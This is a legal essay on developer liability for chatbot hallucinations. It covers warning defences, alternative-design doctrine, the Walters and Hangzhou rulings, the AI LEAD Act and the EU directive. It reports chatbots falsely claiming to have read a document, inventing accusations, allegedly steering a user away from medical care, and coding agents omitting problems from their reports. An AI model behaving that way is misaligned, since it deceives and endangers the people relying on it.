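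A chatbot's false answer could fall under comment j or comment k, depending on whether the user can check it. Comment j requires that a product be safe when its warning is followed. A chatbot that summarizes a document for a journalist meets that requirement if the journalist has the original and can check the summary against it. Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot at midnight has no way to check the diagnosis. Comment k fits that case better, but it is harder to satisfy because the developer would have to show that the danger is unavoidable and that the tool's benefits justify it. A vaccine against a fatal disease easily passes that test, but a chatbot that gives a diagnosis may not if the user could have phoned a doctor.

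Section 402A covers injuries and damage to property, so neither comment applies directly to a false statement that harms someone's reputation. But the first American court to rule on a developer's liability for a defamatory hallucination accepted much the same reasoning under defamation law.

### What Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. He already had a copy of it and a press release about the case. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the company's main brief in *Walters v. OpenAI*, describes the order of the events that followed.

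Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat, pasted only a link to the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT correctly answered that it could not access the internet or read documents. Riehl entered the link again, alone. This time the output included an apology, a statement that ChatGPT had reviewed the document, and a false summary in which a treasurer had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl gave the link a third time and asked "can you read this". ChatGPT answered yes and now named the defendant as Mark Walters.

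Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights and had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl asked for the passage about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one. Riehl searched online, found no such accusation, and discovered that the case number in the output belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked about news coverage, ChatGPT gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, long before the foundation sued. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was invented. Riehl published nothing, and a month later Walters sued OpenAI without first asking for a correction.

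OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. Its terms, which he accepted in January 2023 and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the chat, warned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and told users to evaluate it, with human review where appropriate. A notice at sign-up and login also warned that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information. Throughout the chat, a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." That line describes the danger to someone like Walters better than the usual notice in today's chatbots, which warns only of mistakes. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give what he called "flat-out fictional" answers.

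### Meaning, fault and damages

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the parties don't really dispute the facts that matter. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, summarises her three separate grounds.

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way, given the disclaimers, ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, and its knowledge cutoff date. She added that Riehl himself had not believed it.

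This ground looks weaker than the other two. On a motion for summary judgment, the court must read the evidence in favour of the party opposing it. Walters's lawyer, Monroe (2025), quoted testimony in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* in which Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he had not believed the message about internet access, because later replies contradicted it. Cason answered that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). But people verify a statement, for example by phoning the head of a foundation, because they take it as a claim of fact rather than a parody.

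Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), writing for a New York University legal clinic that supported neither side, had warned the court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* that treating disclaimers as decisive would give AI companies blanket immunity for defamation. They cited *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let writers escape liability for an accusation of crime by adding "I think". They also noted that OpenAI was advertising its GPT-4 model for its "greater accuracy". Goldman, who thought Walters had a terrible case, likewise concluded that no claim of this kind can succeed if such disclaimers are enough.

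To show fault, Walters had to prove at least ordinary negligence, which Georgia measures by what a reasonable publisher with normal professional skill would have done. He offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters called no one to rebut him. Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because of its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucinations and its "robust and recurrent warnings to users" (quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). This finding is the ruling's most direct support for treating a clear warning as reasonable care, but half of it concerns work on the model, so it gives much less support to a developer that only posted warnings.

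Cason also held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so Walters had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. That meant showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Monroe had argued that OpenAI's constant disclaimers proved this awareness, but Cason required evidence about this particular output, and Walters had none.

Cason also ruled against Walters on damages, because he had admitted at his deposition that the output had not harmed him. Georgia law presumes some harm when a false statement accuses a person of a crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a correction and had not proved actual malice.

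### Is it negligent to release a model that hallucinates?

Walters had one argument that did not depend on what Riehl believed. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer told the court that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system on the public" if it invents false statements about people. If that is right, releasing ChatGPT was itself careless, because OpenAI knew it would invent such statements and could not check its answers before users saw them.

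Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Every newspaper knows that it will print something false this year, and its negligence depends on how carefully it tries to avoid doing so. If knowing this were enough to make it negligent, no amount of care could satisfy the duty. "Such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence," she wrote. Under that rule, a developer could not run a language model without facing liability for any mistaken output.

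This answers Walters's argument, but not a narrower one about the model's design. A newspaper editor can read an accusation before printing it and call the person it names. White testified that OpenAI cannot do anything similar for answers its models generate in seconds. A company that cannot inspect each item it supplies has to put its care into the design, and a claimant could ask whether this model, with this error rate, was ready for this use. A court can answer that question with evidence about costs and alternatives, without making the developer pay for every mistake.

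Musser and colleagues proposed something close to this. They wanted claimants to identify specific, unreasonably risky conduct. They suggested that courts borrow from product law to judge a company's decisions before release, and from agency law, which covers the supervision of people who act on one's behalf, to judge what it did afterwards. A developer that heard its model was repeating a false accusation against a named person and did nothing would have a weak defense. Monroe complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had taken steps to stop ChatGPT from repeating the claims about Walters. But Riehl and Walters had both tried to reproduce the error the next day and failed, so the point carried little weight.

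Cason's standard for fault may also not apply to other kinds of claims. In Georgia defamation law, as OpenAI pointed out, the profession largely sets the standard of care. Ordinary negligence law gives less weight to custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm. Their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, and the court found them liable for this even though most tugs carried none. Goldman adds that a market leader like OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to.

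*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, praises the ruling for rewarding developers that both warn users and reduce errors. The ruling also encourages journalists to check what a chatbot gives them, because a newspaper that prints a hallucination can still be sued for libel. That division of work is reasonable where a professional checks the output before the public sees it, but it gives less protection to someone whose employer or neighbour reads a false statement about them and believes it without publishing it.

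Under strict liability, a developer could still offer a tool that causes some harm. If it earned $200 million a year from the tool and caused $20 million of harm, it could pay the claims and raise its prices by about ten percent. Supporters of a warning defense have a better argument when much of a tool's benefit never reaches the developer as revenue, for example because most people use a free version. The developer would then pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit, and might close a tool that does more good than damage. How likely that is depends on the size of the claims, and Cason could not estimate it from a case with no damages.

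### The university campus in Hangzhou

Seven months after Cason's ruling, a Chinese court for online disputes reached a similar result. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes the case as China's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination.

On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The answer described a campus that, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot's replies repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's own website, the next reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

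The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the promise of compensation had no legal effect because an AI system is not a person in Chinese law and cannot act as a company's agent. It also found that Liang had no good reason to treat a randomly generated offer as the company's own commitment.

The court classified the chatbot as a service, so strict product liability did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose to test its quality against, that wrong information is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot foresee or control each answer well. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry. Judge Conway in Florida, by contrast, had treated Character.AI's app as a product for some claims.

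The court set out three duties to decide whether the developer was at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes them in English.

| Duty | What the provider must do | How it applied to Liang's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Review strictly for toxic, harmful or illegal output. | The duty does not extend to guaranteeing that all information is accurate. |
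| Notice of limits | Tell users conspicuously that output may be wrong, and give a timely, explicit warning where safety or other major interests are at stake. | The developer met it with notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. |
| Reliability | Use the technical measures that are standard in the industry. | The developer met it, partly through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. |

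Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in a comment for the Zhejiang newspaper that a provider breaches the duty on prohibited content as soon as such content appears, however hard it tried to prevent it, while the duty on accuracy requires a reasonable effort. A warning satisfies neither duty. A developer that had posted the same notices on a model with no accuracy measures would have breached the duty on accuracy.

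According to CTILS, the court also said that services extending into healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users. Liang's chatbot was not in that group, because it mainly produced text and looked up information. Even so, the court was generous to the developer. Liang had told the chatbot that it was wrong, and it repeated the false answer anyway. Adding a warning at that point, with a link to the university's website, would probably have taken very little effort.

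### Neither claimant suffered a serious injury

A warning is most convincing when the user has already caught the mistake. Liang said that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and had forced him to spend money on checking facts and asserting his rights. He produced no evidence of either loss, and the court found that the hallucination had not materially influenced his decisions. Walters's case was even weaker, since he admitted that he had suffered no harm, and the only reader of the accusation soon learned that it was false.

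Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and the Hangzhou court had not published its full judgment by February 2026. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers regard cases of death or mental harm as unsettled, especially when the user is a child, elderly or mentally vulnerable.

A lawsuit from July 2026 may test that question. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o model repeatedly misdiagnosed a user named Scott, convinced him that medical care was unnecessary and might kill him, and isolated him from relatives who urged him to see a doctor. It also alleges that OpenAI had told the public the model had safeguards for recognising medical crises and encouraging people to get help. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the claims include defective design and failure to warn, and the plaintiff seeks remedies including fixed refusals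 to diagnose or treat and an automatic end to conversations in emergencies.

If the allegations are true, the issues that favored OpenAI against Walters will count against it here, because this user believed the output and was harmed as a result. OpenAI could still cite its terms, under which users agree not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. It could argue, in the spirit of comment j, that ChatGPT is safe for anyone who follows that rule. But Scott allegedly got advice from ChatGPT not to see a professional. A warning that a user accepts when opening an account is unlikely to protect OpenAI much when later, more personal messages contradict it.

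The remedies also bear on whether the failure was unavoidable. OpenAI may be unable to prevent every medical error by a model but able to stop it from diagnosing someone who describes an emergency. Refusals would have a downside, though, because some people who ask a chatbot about symptoms cannot easily see a doctor and may get useful advice from it. A court would have to weigh that downside against the injuries that refusals would prevent, and neither existing ruling did so.

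### What "cannot be fixed" means when models improve

White testified that it is "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a language model might produce such an error. That may well be true, but negligence depends on whether the developer should have taken the next available precaution, not on whether it could have prevented every error. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss.

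Suppose a failure causes ten injuries a year with an average loss of $200,000, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. A developer that declines to spend $5 million a year to prevent those injuries is not negligent. A year later, a new training method can prevent them for $1 million. Leaving the failure in place is now negligent, although the failure and the warning have not changed. A claim that a failure cannot be fixed is therefore true only for a particular date and cost.

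Walters's own case shows how quickly that date can pass. In June 2023, a month after Riehl's chat, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that hallucinations would be a much smaller problem within about two years. Riehl's chat used GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven weeks earlier. In one early study that Musser and colleagues cite, the rate of fabricated citations was 55 percent for GPT-3.5 and 18 percent for GPT-4. In another, on medical literature, the rates were 39.6 and 28.6 percent, and 91.4 percent for Google's Bard. These figures are too old to describe current models, but they show that OpenAI was already selling a better model when it was giving people the worse one. GPT-4 was slower and more expensive to run, which might have justified the choice, but Walters never made OpenAI explain it.

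His lawyers could also have asked about the specific error. ChatGPT was right to refuse when first given the link, since it had no internet access. Making it refuse again when a user re-entered the same link would have prevented what followed, without OpenAI having to solve hallucination in general. Nobody established whether this would have been easy in 2023.

A developer can hardly call a high error rate unavoidable if a rival sells a more accurate model at a similar price. *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, a 2025 comparison of 37 American and Chinese models by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and found a considerable gap between them and the best Chinese models. The Hangzhou test reflects such differences to some extent, because a duty to use standard industry measures becomes more demanding as the industry improves. Xiao Wan, a judge of the Hangzhou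 court, defended the fault standard partly because courts can keep revising what it requires.

Evidence from 2026 does not give courts a reliable failure rate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives too little detail about its hallucination tests. A developer that argues that an error is irreducible should have to disclose more, at least to the court. Failure rates also do not always fall with each release. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, omitted obstacles more often than its predecessor. OpenAI would struggle to call the higher rate unavoidable when its earlier model did better, unless the change that caused the increase also brought benefits that OpenAI could not have achieved otherwise.

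A warning can also become less effective as the tool improves. Suppose a tool gives 10 million answers a month, 1 percent of them wrong, and users check half of what they read. About 50,000 errors get past them. A better version is wrong only 0.6 percent of the time, but users now trust it and check one answer in ten, so 54,000 errors get through. OpenAI noted in 2023 that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". In July 2026, the lawyer Nataly Tedone argued on the media law blog Inforrm that Cason's assumption in *Walters*, that a reasonable user knows not to take ChatGPT's output as fact, will be harder to defend as people come to rely on AI at work.

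In the clinic example, the extra instructions in Codex can already prevent some of the omissions. For those, a warning is a poor substitute for the instructions, which probably cost little. The argument from reasonable care is much stronger for omissions that occur even with the instructions, provided that OpenAI warns programmers about them where they will see the warning.

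## The case that a warning cannot replace a safer design

American product law has a rule for cases like the clinic's, where a developer could either warn about a failure or prevent it. The rule comes from the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting that design makes the product "not reasonably safe". Under comment l to that section, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so if a warning would leave "a significant residuum" of that risk.

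Under the rule, an adequate warning is normally enough if no safer design is reasonably available, so a research tool whose remaining errors nobody can prevent would usually satisfy it. A maker may also rely on a warning that removes nearly all of the danger.

The drafters rejected comment j's assumption that people read warnings and follow them. Users may never receive a warning, may not be paying attention, or may have little motivation to follow it. In their notes, the drafters called comment j "unfortunate language" and cited the law professor Howard Latin, who had used research on cognition to argue that warnings should supplement a reasonably safe design and never replace it.

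In one example, a worker on a rubbish truck loses his balance while jumping onto the back step, and his foot slips into the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but no wording could have stopped him from slipping. A guard over the opening might have kept his foot out. People who use AI at work have similar lapses. A programmer who carefully checks the first report from a coding agent may only skim the fortieth.

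### The tyre that did not fit

The leading case applying comment l is the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was inflating a 16-inch truck tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre showed a worker flying through the air and warned users never to mount it on a rim of that size and never to lean over it while inflating it, as Martinez was doing.

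Martinez agreed that the warning was clear, but he thought the rim was 16 inches because a 16-inch tyre had just come off it. The rim's maker had marked the size in small letters on the inner side, and the wheel was dirty. The most important line on the label was useless to him because he did not know that it applied. Warnings about AI often have the same weakness, since a user may know that some answers are false without being able to tell which ones.

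Martinez argued that Goodrich should have changed the bead, the bundle of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. Goodrich had used a "tape" bead, which had a splice where it could break. The alternative was a thicker single strand that a computer wound into place, without the weak splice. His evidence for it was unusually complete:

- The tyre maker Firestone had described the weakness of the splice in a patent application in 1955.
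- In a 1976 test request, B.F. Goodrich, one of the two companies that later merged to form Goodrich, noted that a mismatched tyre would explode at 73 pounds per square inch. The stated purpose of the test was to develop evidence for lawsuits over broken beads.
- The technology for the safer bead was widely available by 1975. Goodyear adopted it for light truck tyres in 1977, Yokohama in 1981 and General Tire in 1982.
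- Goodrich began using it in some of its own tyres in 1991, a year after making the one that injured Martinez.
- Goodrich's expert testified that a tape bead on the wrong rim might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while a single strand would hold until at least 130.

The expert and a Goodrich engineer both said they would want a relative to inflate a tyre with the safer bead. The engineer also agreed that design matters more than warnings, because people who miss a warning still encounter the design.

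The jury awarded $5.5 million in compensation, which the trial court reduced by $1.4 million because Ford and the rim's maker had settled. An appeals court struck out the punitive damages. In the Texas Supreme Court, Goodrich argued that a tyre could not be defective if it carried a clear warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. The court rejected this argument five to four. It held that a warning is only one factor a jury weighs in deciding whether a design is reasonably safe, so a good warning doesn't defeat a claim by itself.

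### When a warning still wins

Justice Nathan Hecht, who wrote the dissent, agreed that comment j was wrong but thought the majority had gone too far the other way and left too much to juries. Only one other person had ever claimed an injury from mounting a tyre with this kind of label on a 16.5-inch rim. Obeying the label would also have kept a mechanic safe, while the stronger bead would only have reduced the danger, since a mechanic could keep adding air until that bead broke too. Hecht added that careful users pay, through higher prices, for the damages that careless users win.

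The point about the number of accidents is the most persuasive. If a warning leaves almost no injuries, the remaining risk is not significant, and comment l does not require a new design. But whether the risk is significant depends on scale. Hecht counted the labelled tyres in the thousands. One or two injuries among them may look like a low rate for a tyre, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million users could injure thousands of people.

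Some courts give warnings more weight than the Texas majority did. Hecht cited *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), a California appeals case about a household cleaner containing hydrofluoric acid. The court held that jurors could consider the warnings on the bottle when judging the design, even if a safer formula existed. It feared that juries would otherwise drive useful products off the market because they are "dangerous in the abstract but safe when used as directed", such as power saws and garden pesticides. A coding agent with permission to delete files fits that description fairly well.

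Hecht's view later gained support in Texas. In 2015, as chief justice, he wrote the Texas Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*. A worker had died when others tried to move a portable lift while he was on its raised platform, and it tipped over. The court found slight evidence of a safer design but overturned the verdict for his family. The danger was obvious, the lift carried warnings against what the workers did, and the evidence showed no similar accident among more than 100,000 lifts. A developer could win on similar grounds if its warning were specific and its safety record nearly clean.

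### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would apply much of the Third Restatement to AI. In the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin predicted that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

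The bill would treat every AI system as a product, which would settle the question Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* left open. The bill's definition of design covers the choice of training data, training, testing and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). It also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that a coding agent's omission falls outside the design because no engineer intended it.

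Under the bill, a claimant who alleges a defective design must generally meet the same test as under section 2(b). The claimant does not have to show a reasonable alternative design if the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable". The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define this phrase. The Third Restatement illustrates a similar exception with an exploding novelty cigar, a product so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell it in any form. An app built to draw children into sexual conversations would probably qualify. A general chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice probably would not, because it has many other uses.

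Developers would also face strict liability for a product in a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The section on alternative designs refers to the negligence claim but not the strict liability claim, so a claimant could argue that strict liability requires no alternative design. The sponsors may not have intended this result, and whether the argument succeeds would affect nearly every case under the bill.

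Under another rule, a developer need not warn about a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user, but courts would presume that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. A developer could argue that an adult needed no warning that chatbots make mistakes because everybody knows it. That would be much harder to argue about a 14-year-old like Sewell Setzer. The rule applies only to claims about missing or inadequate warnings, so the argument would not answer a design claim by either user.

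Title II of the bill would make a contract term unenforceable if it waives any right, closes off any court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm that the bill covers. This would probably void OpenAI's waivers of jury trials and class actions, and might void its arbitration clause. Its $100 liability cap for free accounts would be hard to defend as reasonable after a serious injury. The bill also counts financial loss and damage to reputation as harm, so the programmer and the clinic could sue over lost money that most states now leave to contract law.

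The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* showed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it. But the idea behind it has supporters elsewhere in Congress. In September, Reuters reported that senators were discussing a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

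### The European Union's directive

A European law that is about to take effect goes further. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products. It originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", which closed a one-day gap between the old rules and the new. A model launched in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive unless a later update changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

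Article 4 lists software among products. The recitals, which explain a directive's purpose and guide courts in reading it, add that this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. A developer could not avoid the rules by calling its chatbot a service, as Character Technologies tried to do in Florida.

One recital could still give developers a defence, because it excludes "information" from the definition of a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer might argue that the advice was only information. An injured user would reply that the software produced the advice, and that the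 directive covers damage software causes "through its execution". The user's argument seems better, since a newspaper merely carries its columnist's words, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, not by what the particular user expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including labelling, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, so a warning is still relevant. Under recital 31, however, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product", which is close to what a system card does.

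A developer could still dispute whether its product is "otherwise" defective. A kitchen knife is not defective because it cuts, and a developer could similarly argue that the public does not expect a chatbot to be right every time. That argument is more convincing when a chatbot gives a wrong date than when it encourages someone to refuse medical care. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which weakens the defence that nobody expected what a model did.

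The directive does not require a claimant to prove that a safer design existed, though such proof would help. Under Article 7(3), a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, so the patient in the clinic example could not win merely by pointing to GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of omissions.

Article 11 gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer can hardly use this defence for a failure mode it has published. Nor can it defend itself by arguing that a known defect was too difficult to fix.

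Article 15 of the directive bars any contract term or national law that limits or excludes liability "in relation to the injured person". That wording does not stop businesses from dividing the cost among themselves afterwards, so a clause requiring a business customer to cover the developer's losses might survive. Under Article 13, if Codex was defective, the patient could recover the whole loss from OpenAI even if the programmer's carelessness contributed to it. In an American case, the jury's division of the blame could leave OpenAI owing only part of that loss.

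The directive covers fewer losses than the AI LEAD Act would. It compensates people, not companies, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Someone in Mark Walters's position would get nothing for a false accusation, and the programmer could not recover income lost from a ruined contract. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were still divided in October over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

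Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the Bundestag had passed the bill. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), published on a German technology site, told readers to expect the new rules for apps and AI systems from 9 December.

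Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026), who builds his own software there, found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so until Austria acts, someone harmed there will have to rely on the existing statute. Courts must read that statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

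### What a safer chatbot could look like

A claimant who has to prove a reasonable alternative design must do more than criticise the existing one. Four alternatives are the most obvious for a chatbot.

| Alternative design | Evidence that it would have helped | What users might lose |
|---|---|---|
| End a dangerous conversation or pass it to a trained person | The logs contain signs of a crisis before the harm, and a detector picks up the same signs in similar conversations. | An abrupt ending may leave a person in crisis alone. Passing the conversation on means that a stranger reads private messages. |
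| Check answers against sources before showing them | With the check in place, the system gives the false answer much less often. | Answers take longer and cost more, and some questions get no answer because no source is available. |
| Refuse a class of request, such as a diagnosis in an emergency | The harmful answer belongs to that class, and rewording the question does not easily defeat the refusal. | People who cannot see a doctor lose advice that may be useful. |
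| Delay the release | A particular test or repair would have been ready by a particular date and would have dealt with the failure. | Everyone waits for the new model, including people whom it would have served better than the old one. |

A delay is the hardest of these to present as a design. Waiting three months does not make a model safer unless the developer uses the time to change it, so the claimant has to show what the developer would have found and fixed. The argument for delay may fit better in a negligence claim about the decision to release. It could also support a design claim under the AI LEAD Act, because the bill counts testing as part of the design.

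A claimant could also follow Martinez's example and prove that a safeguard was feasible by showing that a rival offered it, that the developer used it in another product, or that the developer's engineers had tested it. Later changes to the product can help too, though federal courts restrict their use as evidence. If the developer made a change after the injury, the claimant cannot use it to prove that the original design was defective, but can use it to prove that the change was possible if the developer denies this. The restriction does not cover changes made between the product's release and the injury.

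The cost of a safeguard includes the engineers' time and the extra computing for each answer. A check that adds a tenth of a cent to each answer would cost a developer $1 million a day if it gives a billion answers a day. The claimant might therefore propose checking only medical answers. If these were one answer in fifty, the cost would fall to $20,000 a day.

Proving a safeguard's effect is harder for a chatbot than for a tyre, because a model can respond differently to the same words, so a single replay of the conversation proves very little. An expert could run the conversation 100 times without the safeguard and 100 times with it. Suppose the harmful answer appears 40 times without the safeguard and 3 times with it. If the safeguard never causes a harmful answer itself, the chance that it would have prevented the one that harmed the claimant is (40 − 3) ÷ 40, or about 93 percent. Civil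 courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so the claimant would succeed on this point. If the safeguard reduced the count only from 40 to 25, the chance would be about 38 percent and the claimant would probably lose, although the same safeguard would prevent more than a third of such harms across all users.

The experiment also requires the model as it was on the day of the harm, and the developer may have the only copy. An American claimant can demand it when the parties exchange evidence before trial. Under Articles 9 and 10 of the European directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask for relevant evidence. If the developer fails to hand it over, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but proving it would be excessively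 difficult, for example because the system is technically complex.

Many proposals will run into trouble because they make the product less useful. Suppose a million people talk to a chatbot in a week and 1,000 of them are in a real crisis. A detector that catches 90 percent of the crises and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 900 people in danger and 9,990 who are not, or about eleven false alarms for each correct one. If the design ends every flagged conversation, thousands of people lose a harmless chat, and some of the 900 lose the only conversation they were having. If it instead shows a crisis line's number and offers to connect the user to a person, a false alarm takes up a few seconds. The strength of a claim based on this detector could therefore depend on what the chatbot does after it flags a conversation.

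For the clinic's patient, the best alternative design may use no AI. A short conventional program could compare the list of files Codex was supposed to move with the files it actually moved, and print any difference at the top of the report. This check would work even when the model left the problem out of its report, and it would take almost nothing away from users. It would not catch omissions in tasks without such a list, but the patient only has to show that it would have caught this one and would have been a sensible feature for similar jobs.

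### Does the test have a stopping point?

Developers can object that every model looks as if it could have been safer once its failure is known. Software makes this problem worse, because one more sentence in the system prompt might have prevented almost any particular harmful conversation. If a jury can always find such a sentence, they can argue, developers are liable for every harm and the requirement to prove a defect no longer limits liability.

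The test for a safer alternative applies to the design as a whole. In *Martinez*, the Texas Supreme Court agreed that an alternative is not reasonable if it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but created other dangers at least as great. It also accepted that the law does not require a maker to "destroy the utility of his product in order to make it safe". An instruction that would block one fatal conversation must therefore be judged by its effect on every other conversation. If it also stops the chatbot from discussing grief or medication, it may do more harm than good.

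Under both the Third Restatement and the AI LEAD Act, the claimant also has to show that, when the developer sold or distributed the product, the risk was foreseeable and the alternative was available, so a method that researchers discovered a year later does not count.

Cost limits how many precautions the law can demand. Suppose a first check on medical answers costs $3 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm, and a second check costs another $3 million but prevents only $1 million more. Only the first is a reasonable alternative design, even though a model with both would be safer. Real figures will be rougher, and a jury that has just heard about a death may not weigh them calmly. Hecht's dissent is strongest here, because the majority in *Martinez* never described a case in which a judge could stop a claim before it reached the jury, though his later opinion in *Genie* did.

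Consumer choice is another possible limit. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, defends people's interest in choosing cheaper but less safe products. A novelist may reasonably want a model that will write about suicide without interruption, and a developer could offer one to adults who ask for it. The consumer-choice argument has little force when the person harmed is a child or a patient who had no part in the choice.

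Relying on warnings instead would not set a clearer limit on liability. A claimant can nearly always argue, without building or testing anything, that a warning should have been larger, more specific or in a different place. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the Third Restatement, called failure to warn "a doctrine in distress" and complained that claimants can get such claims to a jury with rhetoric alone. A design claim at least requires an alternative that the developer's engineers can test and criticise.

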